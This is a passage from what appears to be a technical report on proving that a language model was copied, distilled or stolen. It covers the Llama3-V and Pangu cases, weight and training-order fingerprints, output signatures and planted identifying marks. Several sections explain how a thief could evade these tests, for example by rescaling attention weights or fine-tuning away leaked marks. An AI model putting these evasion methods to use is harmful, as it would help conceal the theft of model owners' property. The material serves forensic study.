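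The two students responded quickly, acknowledging on June 2 that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. The next day they apologized for "not doing the full diligence to verify and peer review the novelty". Zhu and Zhao (2024), in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model*, reported that the students were still waiting for a response from the third developer. Taken literally, the students admitted to a similar design and a failure to check its originality, but not to copying the weights. The team also hid the model from the public, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*. The apology and withdrawal largely settled the matter without any formal test of the weights.

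### Pangu Pro MoE: a correlation and a denial

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper accused Huawei of upcycling the model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B, a suspicion that this time came from the weights.

The fingerprint uses the four weight matrices in each layer's attention component. Two of them, called query and key, determine which earlier words the model draws on. The value and output matrices carry the information from those words onward. Yoon and colleagues chose attention because upcycling can leave it largely intact while it rebuilds the rest of the layer. They proceeded as follows:

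1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in the query matrix. This measures how widely the weights spread around their average.
2. List the results from the first layer to the last.
3. Normalize the list by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation.
4. Do the same for the other model, stretching the shorter list by interpolation if one model has fewer layers.
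5. Calculate the correlation between the two lists, then repeat everything for the key, value and output matrices.

If a and b are the normalized lists and L is the number of layers, the correlation is

r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_L b_L) / L

It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Here is the calculation for three invented five-layer models, with the standard deviations in thousandths:

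| Model | Spread in layers 1 to 5 | Correlation with the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 20, 22, 25, 23, 30 | 1 |
| Altered copy | 10, 11, 13, 11, 15 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 | 0.87 |

The copy's weights are half as large as the owner's, but this doesn't change the correlation. Reordering the numbers within a matrix doesn't change it either, so the fingerprint still works after reshuffling that would make a direct comparison fail.

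Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs in a group of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also plotted the fingerprints of models with a known history. An Nvidia model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1-70B had almost the same curves as its parent. Alibaba upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from a smaller model, and its curves were still similar to the original's.

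A second piece of evidence was the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. Like the special symbols in Llama3-V, the notice indicates that developers reused code. Open-source licenses commonly require developers to keep such notices, and a company that wanted to hide its model's origin would have had good reason to delete this one.

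Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged that its developers had used other open-source code and said they had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Using Ascend chips does not rule out copying, because a company can continue training someone else's weights on its own hardware.

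The accusers' credibility was harder to assess than their numbers. According to zhangxinyue, the GitHub post was anonymous, and its writer claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

The unrelated model in the table above scores 0.87, about the same as Pangu's query matrices. It shares nothing with the owner's model except that the spread of its weights grows from the first layer to the last. Any two lists with a common trend will correlate, and models of similar design could easily develop one without copying. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the fingerprint reduces all the weights of each matrix type to 48 numbers.

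The comparison group offers limited protection against this. Correlations between different Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to natural variation among models from one developer. If some of those pairs started from separate random weights, unrelated models can come close to Pangu's score. If none did, the pairs can't be used to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag unrelated models. The group is also small. Apart from Pangu, it contains ten models to compare with Qwen2.5-14B, so ranking Pangu against them cannot give a p-value below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The standard p-value for a correlation can be far smaller, but it treats the layers as independent observations, and neighboring layers tend to resemble each other.

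*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), an earlier version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper, warned that existing fingerprints "may mistakenly flag models trained on similar data as being related". An experiment with four small models in the later version gives this worry some support. The models that shared only their training data had unrelated embeddings but some common patterns in their attention matrices, the part of the model that the Pangu accusation relied on.

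Zhang and Goldstein later tested the attention fingerprint in a benchmark comparison. Only their own method scored perfectly on both measures, so the fingerprint must have fallen short on at least one.

The fingerprint would also be easy to evade. Someone could double all the query weights in one layer and halve the key weights, and a model with a design like Qwen2.5's would still give exactly the same answers, because attention depends on the product of the two. The same trick works for the value and output weights. By choosing a different factor for each layer, a copier could scramble all four lists with very little effort. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence of independence. Such a disguise cannot have produced the high correlation for Pangu, but the fingerprint alone is not enough to explain that correlation.

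As a separate check, Zhang compared the embeddings of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B using the rotation method described in the previous section. The result pointed to reused weights. It is much harder to explain without copying than the correlation is, because a shared trend across layers would not make hundreds of individual coordinates line up, and similar training data did not do so in the small-model experiment. The models have different tokenizers, but the method needs only the tokens they share.

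Even so, Huawei has not withdrawn its denial, and the later version of the paper, by Zhang and Goldstein, lists Pangu among "models of unclear origin". If Huawei did start from Qwen, it would have been wrong not to credit Alibaba and to claim that it had trained the model from scratch, but it would not have stolen anything secret, because Alibaba had already published the weights.

### What would work against a closed rival

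Statements by the people involved resolved two of the three cases, and weight tests alone have resolved none. An owner can't count on a similar statement from a competitor. Mensch was speaking for the company whose model had leaked, and had no rival to accuse. The students had put their names to a project that anyone could download and examine, so a denial would not have held up for long. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can deny copying without letting outsiders inspect the model, and it has more to lose by confessing.

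| Case | Suspect's weights | Weights of the alleged source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu | Public | Private | Mistral confirmed the leak |
| Llama3-V | Public until withdrawn | Public | Two developers apologized |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Public | Public | Huawei denied copying |
| Stolen frontier model | Private | Private | |

Without access to the suspect model's weights, an examiner could not calculate the attention fingerprint, compare embeddings, or load one model's file into the other's code. The bamboo-slip test would still be possible because it requires only questions and answers. An owner could run a similar test on any skill that its model learned from unpublished data, provided the skill is too obscure for a rival to have picked up elsewhere. But a frontier developer's rival is much more likely than the Llama3-V team to have distilled the owner's model on a large scale, and a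 distilled model may learn its teacher's rare skills and mistakes.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they became known after someone published the suspect model and outsiders examined it. A thief who never released the weights would have avoided most of the checks that exposed these copies.

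## What can an owner prove from a model's answers alone?

An owner can question a rival's model as a customer even when the rival keeps it on its own servers. The owner can then count how often the two models give the same answers, although independently trained models can also agree a great deal. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tried an existing test of this kind on two open Pythia models, which were trained separately but on mostly the same text. The two models had a similarity score of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 that one of them scored with its own fine-tuned descendant. The test wrongly declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

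The owner therefore needs a trace of its training run that a rival could not have reproduced by training on the same text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the order of the training data leaves such a trace.

### A trace of the training order

Developers usually shuffle their training documents, so each passage comes up at a random point in training. Each update to the weights partly overwrites earlier ones, so the finished model gives a passage a slightly higher probability if it came late in training than if it had come early. A copy of the model inherits this tendency.

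An owner that has kept a log of the order can look for it in a suspect:

1. Draw a random sample of n passages from the training data and look up the position t of each.
2. Obtain the probability S(x) that the suspect gives to each passage x.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between log S(x) and t.

A positive ρ means that the suspect finds the owner's later passages more predictable. The difficulty is that passages differ in predictability for much bigger reasons. A standard copyright notice is easy to predict wherever it came in training. The second version of the test removes most of this variation with a reference model, which must be independent of the owner's training order. If R(x) is the probability that the reference gives to the passage, the owner correlates t with

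log S(x) − log R(x)

The following figures are invented.

| Position in training | Suspect's log-probability per token | Reference's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −4.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −2.6 | −2.9 | 0.3 |

The suspect's own log-probabilities have a correlation of −0.3 with the order, and the differences have a correlation of 0.9.

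Real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. The p-value comes from the statistic

ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

which follows a known distribution (Student's t) if the suspect is independent. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence at all. A million passages give about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models that had 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The developers of both families have published their training data in the order it was used. The paper reports a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, although its appendix lists seven larger values. Three of the exceptions were small Pythia models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so a thief who evaded the test this way would also ruin much of the stolen model.

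One OLMo model still carried a detectable trace of the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The trace was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for owners of frontier models, although nobody has published a test on one.

The paper is inconsistent about how much text the main tests used. The main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for most of the OLMo tests. The appendix gives 100,000 and 1 million sequences of 64 tokens each, or 6.4 million and 64 million tokens, with more for one OLMo version.

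The strength of the result depends heavily on the reference model. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and 20 million tokens of text, the p-value was 0.21 with no reference. It fell to 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3-8B as the reference, and to 10⁻¹⁹ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. A frontier developer is unlikely to have trained its best model twice, but it may have smaller models trained on similar data in another order. A Pythia reference of this kind, with 1.4 billion weights, still gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹.

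### Why shared data cannot cause a match

Suppose a rival happened to train on exactly the same documents as the owner. Its model would predict some of them better than others, but it could match the owner's order only by chance, because the owner assigned the documents' positions at random. The p-value is the exact probability of a match at least that close occurring by chance. The owner therefore needs no comparison group, as in the weight test based on shuffled hidden units.

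The two versions of Pythia provide a good check because one set of models was trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the 12-billion-weight model trained on the full Pile against both training orders. The p-value was 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for its own order and 0.95 for the order of the version without duplicates. A widely used Pythia model also appears to be mislabeled. It is documented as trained on the version without duplicates, but it matched the order of the full Pile with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

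The argument depends on the owner having shuffled its training documents. If the owner had trained on them in date order, a rival that gave extra weight to recent text could match the order without copying. Developers often train in several phases with different data, so the owner should run the test within a phase whose documents it shuffled. If the owner started from public weights, it should use only the order of its own later training, because any model built from those weights also reflects the earlier order.

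### Running the test on a commercial service

The fine-tuned models in these trials were all open, so the researchers could compute the probability of any passage. If a commercial service returns only text, the owner can send the first part of a training passage, ask for the next token, and record whether it matches the real one. A single reply is a very crude estimate of that token's probability, but the errors largely average out over millions of passages.

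Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this on an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, using 3 million passages and 16 tokens of context for each. One reply per passage gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and four replies gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated that a test with 64 million tokens would typically bring the p-value below 10⁻³ and would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

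However, the text-only version has not been shown to work on a rival's commercial chatbot. Its trial used the original OLMo model, which continues whatever text it receives. A commercial chatbot has had further training to answer questions, and the rival may add hidden instructions to every request, so the chatbot might comment on a fragment of a web page instead of continuing it. The rival could also notice a customer sending millions of such fragments and block the account.

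The researchers also considered an owner that cannot query the suspect and has only text the suspect may have produced, such as posts from a social media account. Their first method counts how many short phrases in the text also occur in each batch of training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. This requires a lot of text. For an unaltered Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million.

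Their second method needs much less text but more computing power. The owner takes a copy of its model saved near the end of training and repeats the last few percent of the run several times, shuffling the data differently each time. It then checks whether the suspect's text is more probable under the real model than under these retrained versions. With existing versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments on tiny models, the method lost its power once the suspect had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

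### Would a distilled student match too?

The null hypothesis in the training-order test is that the suspect is independent of the owner's training run. A student distilled from the owner's model is not independent, because the order of the training data influenced the owner's weights, which influenced the answers the student learned from. A low p-value is therefore valid evidence against independent training, but it does not rule out distillation.

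Weight comparisons avoid this problem, because a teacher's answers do not depend on the order of its hidden units. The order of its training data does affect its answers slightly, and the tests on text found in the wild confirm that some trace of that order reaches the model's ordinary output, where a student could learn it.

Nobody knows whether enough of the trace would survive distillation to produce a match. Neither the paper's main experiments nor its appendices include a distilled student. All the suspects that should have matched were the original models or models built from their weights. A student would probably show a weaker trace than a copy, since the trace is already faint in the teacher's text. A student that learned from full output probabilities might show more of it than one that learned from text. An owner could find out by distilling its own model and testing the student.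 Without that experiment, a match could mean copying, distillation or routing.

### The shape of a model's outputs

Another test uses the mathematics of a model's last layer, and a match would be much harder to explain by distillation. Before choosing each token, a model summarizes the text so far in a list of d numbers, called the final hidden state. It multiplies this list by a weight matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

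The vocabulary is much larger than d. Llama 3-70B has 128,256 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, so its 128,256 scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. If a model had three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each output would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. The final weights determine the angle of that plane. Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by the same constant added to every score, which the examiner can remove by subtracting the average.

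This plane identifies a model but is easy to forge. Anyone who collects roughly d complete outputs can work out where the plane lies and adjust another model's outputs to fall on it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) studies a stricter constraint. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before the last multiplication, which places it on a sphere. The final weights then stretch and rotate the sphere into the equivalent of an ellipse in thousands of dimensions.

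In a two-dimensional example, suppose the owner's final weights stretch a circle of radius 1 to three times its width. Every output (x, y) must then satisfy

x² / 9 + y² = 1

The output (1.8, 0.8) gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so it lies on the owner's ellipse. The output (1.8, 0.5) gives 0.61, so it must have come from a different model. For a real model, the examiner uses the known final weights to undo the stretching, then checks that the result has the standard length.

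Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from four open models from different families. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's, even after the researchers had forged the flat-plane signature. The check also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 model from a version saved shortly before training ended. The researchers did not test a distilled student, but a student with its own final layer should be easier to distinguish from its teacher than two nearly identical stages of one training run are from each other.

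Because the signature is so precise, a thief could remove it by changing the last layer's weights or slightly altering the reported probabilities. Fine-tuning that leaves the last layer alone should preserve the signature, since only that layer determines the ellipse. Ordinary quantization should also preserve it, because developers generally leave the last layer at full precision.

Access is a bigger problem. The examiner needs log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at a single step, but many services report 20 or none. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log-probabilities. On some of its models, customers could work around the limit and get the full set by raising the score of one token after another until each appeared in the list. A rival with a stolen model doesn't have to offer log-probabilities or let customers adjust scores.

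Forging an ellipse without the final weights appears impractical. The forger would first have to reconstruct it from the model's outputs, and the number of outputs needed grows with the square of d. The researchers estimated the following costs at OpenAI's prices in September 2025.

| Model | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 million | About $151,000 |
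| Llama 3-70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 33.6 million | About $16.5 million |

Fitting the ellipse to these outputs would be even harder. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation for a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on the 64 processors used in the study.

The owner has the final weights, though, so it could easily invent outputs that lie on its own ellipse and claim that they came from the rival. A match would convince others only if a neutral party collected the outputs.

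### Questions chosen to expose descendants

Neither a list of the training order nor detailed log-probabilities are necessary if the owner can find questions that its own model answers in an unusual way. The 300 prompts that Hu and colleagues built, described earlier, are one such set. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, needed only 20, all multiple-choice questions. They made each one as follows:

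1. Ask the owner's model an ordinary question with four options and note its answer, say B.
2. Choose an option that the model considers very unlikely, say D.
3. Use the model's weights to search for a string of text that makes it answer D when placed before the question.
4. Stop as soon as the string works reliably, because stronger strings also start to mislead unrelated models.

The examiner then sends the altered questions to the suspect model and counts how often it picks the planned wrong answer. The same strings should often work on a descendant, since it inherits most of the weights that the search exploited. The table gives the average share of planned answers for four open models, their descendants, and independent models.

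| Source model | Source itself | Descendants | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 3-8B | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% |

Wu and colleagues measured the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. The AUC was 1 for three of the source models and 0.944 for Llama 3-8B, an average of 0.986. Three older methods averaged between 0.79 and 0.91.

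An AUC near 1 can make the evidence about an individual suspect look stronger than it is. Suppose a suspect gives 9 of the 20 planned answers for Llama 3-8B, about the average for a descendant. If every descendant had a 45% chance of giving each planned answer and every independent model a 29% chance, that result would be only about three times as probable for a descendant as for an independent model. The researchers also tested only 8 to 11 independent models for each source, too few to establish that false alarms are rare. When they queried Llama 3-8B's chat version through a commercial service, it gave only 29% of the planned answers, although three unrelated models gave 12% or fewer.

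The set also detects distillation. The researchers trained a Llama 2-7B student on 2,472 of Mistral-7B's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, with none of the special strings. This raised the student's AUC against unrelated models from 0.31 to 0.88. They present this as an advantage because it helps an owner catch unauthorized distillation. But it also means that a match has at least two possible explanations, stolen weights and distillation.

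This general approach also seems to work on larger models. Hu and colleagues extended their test to models with 14 billion and 20 billion weights and again found high detection rates with almost no false alarms. The descendants that the test missed had often lost much of their ability. Among those of Mistral-7B, scores on general benchmarks had fallen by about 20%.

Keeping the questions secret is harder, because the owner reveals each one to the rival by asking it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who knew all the questions could fine-tune a copy to evade them completely. Wu and colleagues leaked half of their questions to an attacker, who trained the copy to stop giving the planned answers to them. Many of the unleaked questions still worked, especially when the researchers had scattered the misleading text through the question instead of putting it at the front. An owner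 should therefore hold some questions back for a later examination.

### Are two services running the same model?

Routing and unaltered theft raise a narrower question: whether the suspect's answers come from exactly the same model as the owner's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat it as a comparison of two samples. The examiner sends the same prompts to both services several times and measures how similar the replies are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test statistic is

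D = (average similarity within the first sample) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If two replies from the same service agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different services also agree at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If two from different services agree at only 7, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 7 = 10. Shuffling the replies between the two samples many times, and recomputing D each time, shows how large D would get by chance.

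The null hypothesis is that the models are the same, so a low p-value is evidence of a difference, while a high one may only mean that the samples were too small. With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantization and hidden text watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the published weights.

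This sensitivity is a weakness in a theft investigation, because finding a difference does little to clear a suspect. The test could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, so a stolen model would soon test as different once fine-tuned. Even an unaltered copy may test as different on another company's machines. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of services that offered the same model in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). They found detectable differences in 14 pairs, which they attributed to quantization and low-level software.

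Most of these tests were designed for customers who fear that a seller has substituted a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. They caution that a match with another specific model is evidence, but not proof, of what is running. An owner that buys access to a rival's model through such a reseller might test the wrong model.

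Partial routing is harder to detect because most of the replies come from the rival's own model. The closest research concerns sellers who substitute another model for a small share of requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes an older test that ranks each reply from the service against about 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, with 200 requests, adapted versions of this test and of Gao and colleagues' test never detected substitution in 10% of requests when the thresholds allowed for the different settings that honest services use.

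API-TAIL itself scores each reply by how surprising it is to the advertised model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

A token's surprise is minus its log-probability under the model, and its excess is that surprise minus the average surprise at that point under the model's own probabilities. A reply's z is its total excess divided by the square root of the total variance of the surprise, so a 100-token reply with a total excess of 30 and a variance of 1 per token has a z of 3. The method first adjusts for the service's overall randomness setting, then counts the replies with a z above 3. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of trials. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the main substitute in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

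An owner has its own model's weights, so it could score a rival's replies in this way. But API-TAIL looks for a few replies from other models among many from a known model. If a rival forwards a tenth of its requests, the owner has to find a few replies from its own model among many from an unknown one, and nobody appears to have tested the method for this.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin can also estimate the share of replies that come from a second model. Their method asks the service for random digits or coin flips, because language models are poor at randomness and each has its own biases. It then counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. If a share a of that model's own replies look unusual, along with a share q of the second model's, and a share f of the replies received, the estimated share from the second model is

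(f − a) / (q − a)

If a is 5%, q is 60% and f is 16%, the estimate is 20%. In trials on commercial models with sufficiently different habits, the method detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When it had samples from the second model, its estimates were accurate to within 4 percentage points. An owner can supply samples from its own model, but it would also need replies that it knew came only from the rival's model, and the rival controls the only source of those.

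Both methods also assume that the service chooses at random which requests to pass on. A rival that forwarded only difficult programming tasks would handle a request for random digits itself, so its answers would show no sign of forwarding. The owner would do better to check its own traffic, as described earlier, using the kinds of request the rival has most reason to forward.

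## Do identifying marks planted in a model survive theft?

The tests described so far look for traces that ordinary training leaves by accident. An owner can also prepare for theft by planting a fingerprint, for example by teaching the model to answer a secret prompt in a way that no other model would. If a rival's model later gives the same answer, the owner has evidence without needing the rival's weights or log-probabilities. But according to Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, planting a fingerprint alters the model, takes extra computing, and can't protect a model that others already have.

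### Secret prompts and planned answers

An early design, in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), uses ten prompts. Each is a meaningless string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The owner fine-tunes the model to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog, and includes about 50 ordinary examples to help preserve its normal behavior. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights this way took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The paper reported that later fine-tuning erased none of the marks.

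In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) start with ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable but repeatable number, determines the answer to each question. Its input includes all ten questions and the whole list, so the owner can't simply choose convenient answers after questioning a suspect. They fine-tuned each model until it gave every planned answer with a probability of at least 90%, even when its hidden instructions varied. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, though one model's score on mathematics problems fell by 6%. The researchers count two planned answers out of ten as a match.

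To find the chance of an accidental match, let k be the number of secret prompts, q the chance that an unrelated model gives the planned answer to any one of them, and m the number of matches required. If the prompts are independent, the chance of m or more matches is

P = Σ C(k, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to i = k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of k. Before planting, the models in the study gave the planned answers less than once in 1,000 tries on average, so Russinovich and colleagues set q to 0.001. For ten prompts and two matches, it is easiest to subtract the chances of no match and exactly one match from 1:

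P = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

The table compares an unrelated model with a copy that has lost most of its marks and now gives each planned answer only 20% of the time.

| Matches required out of 10 | Unrelated model passes | Damaged copy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 89% |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 62% |
| 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 32% |

If the test requires two matches, the damaged copy is about 14,000 times as likely to pass as the unrelated model. Using more prompts makes the two easier to tell apart. With 1,000 prompts and ten matches required, an unrelated model would pass about once in 9 million tests, while a copy that had kept only 5% of its marks would almost always pass.

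The weak point is q, the chance that an unmarked model gives a planned answer. The researchers measured it on the models they later marked, not on models from other developers, and a chatbot that often begins with "Sure" could match several prompts. After fine-tuning, one of their copies needed 270 attempts for a 99% chance of giving two planned answers, but repeated questioning also raises the false-alarm rate. If an owner asked each of the ten questions 25 times and counted a question as matched after any success, an unrelated model with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt would match at least two questions 2.4% of the time.

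### Thousands of marks in one model

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) limit q, the chance that an unrelated model gives the planted answer, without measuring it. Their prompts are ordinary English. For each prompt, they rank the model's possible next tokens by probability, skip the top ones that together account for 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. This produces a sensible but unusual answer, such as "Deutsch" to a question about Germany's official language. As long as the random choice stays secret, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it, whatever data it was trained on.

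One in three sounds high, but the evidence adds up over many marks. With M marks, n candidates for each answer and m matches, the false-alarm rate is at most

exp(−(2 / M) × (m − M / n)²)

If a suspect gives 500 of 1,000 planned answers and n is 3, this limit is about 7 × 10⁻²⁵.

The researchers planted 24,576 marks in Llama 3.1-8B with little loss on general benchmarks. When they planted 1,024 marks and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, 77% of the marks survived. With 8,192 marks, more than 60% survived. When the researchers left out the steps that kept the marked model close to the original, 97% of the 1,024 marks survived, but the average benchmark score was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

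With so many marks available, an owner can give each hosting firm a copy with a different set, then use the marks to identify whose copy leaked. Several firms could compare their copies and suppress any answer on which the copies disagree. To counter this, the researchers assign each mark to a random selection of copies, so that colluding firms will share some marks. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, about 500 marks per copy were enough to identify at least one colluder almost every time.

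An owner can also write an identifier directly into the weights, an approach that Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) survey in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. For instance, the owner could give each copy a different ordering of its hidden units as a serial number, since reordering them doesn't change the model's answers. But the owner would need the suspect model's weights to read the number, and a thief could erase it by reordering the units again. Comparing weights can already show that one model descends from another, so the mark would mainly help identify which copy leaked.

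### Marks without a fixed answer

A fixed answer is easy to forget and easy to spot. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, instead spread a faint statistical pattern over everything the model writes in one language or on one subject. Their main example is French. At each point in a text, a secret key and the preceding token select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". The owner trains the model to favor green tokens in French and to behave as before elsewhere. To test a suspect, the owner asks about 1,000 questions in French, at a cost of roughly $0.20, and counts the green tokens. If N of L tokens are green, then

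z = (N − L / 4) / √(3L / 16)

An unmarked model should produce about 2,500 green tokens in 10,000. A suspect model that produces 2,700 has a z-score of 4.6, and an unmarked model would score that high by chance in about two of every million tests.

Gloaguen and colleagues reported almost no loss of quality, but their main evidence was benchmark accuracy. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, marked Llama 3.1-8B in the same way and asked it to write stories in French. Its accuracy on French benchmarks fell from 64% to 61%, but the average score an AI judge gave its stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. Few companies would sell a model that had become that much worse at writing French. A much weaker mark could not be detected reliably.

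Hwang and colleagues propose favoring a green token only when the model already rates it nearly as high as its first choice. Each answer then provides less evidence, but the owner can combine the evidence from many answers. In two versions of this design, the marked model's French was only 2% and 4% worse than the original's on perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text.

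In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) plant knowledge in the model instead. They wrote more than 300 short texts about two invented families, with six members in all, and trained the model on these texts. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of a text and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. ModelBest's unpublished bamboo-slip data accidentally served as the same kind of mark. Models marked with invented families did slightly better on average across 12 benchmarks than models with the two 2024 marks.

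### Fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Some designs survive ordinary changes to a model much better than others. The table covers models with 1 billion to 13 billion weights. Merging combines the weights of two models, in this case a marked Llama 2 and a mathematics model.

| Design | Fine-tuning, designers' tests | Fine-tuning, others' tests | Quantization | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | No marks lost | Reliable in 1 of 18 cases | Survived 8-bit and 4-bit | Quickly erased |
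| Chain & Hash | Match still possible in every case | No marks left in 8 of 9 cases | Survived 8-bit | Quickly erased |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 60% to 77% of marks kept | Reliable in 1 of 18 cases | Survived 8-bit; 4-bit in 1 of 3 models | |
| French watermark | Reliable in 18 of 18 cases | Still detectable | Survived 8-bit and 4-bit | |
| KinGuard | Scores of 62% to 100% | | | Scores near 100% |

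KinGuard's scores are AUCs, for which 50% is chance, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. A score of 62% is therefore weak evidence, and it is not directly comparable to the share of secret answers that survived in another design.

Some of the disagreement between designers and other researchers comes from how they questioned the models. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counted a mark as surviving if the planned answer was still the most likely next token. Gloaguen and colleagues used chat models and found that a short hidden instruction could defeat the same design on two of three models, even without fine-tuning. Russinovich and colleagues got a similar result by telling a marked model to talk like a pirate. A rival's chatbot will almost certainly have hidden instructions, so these less favorable tests are closer to what an owner would face.

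Most of these comparisons come from researchers with a competing design to promote. Shao and colleagues built a neutral benchmark of 149 models, but it covers only fingerprints that nobody planted. These tests also used much milder compression than the roughly one bit per weight that Brown and colleagues considered for smuggling out a stolen model.

### Deliberate removal

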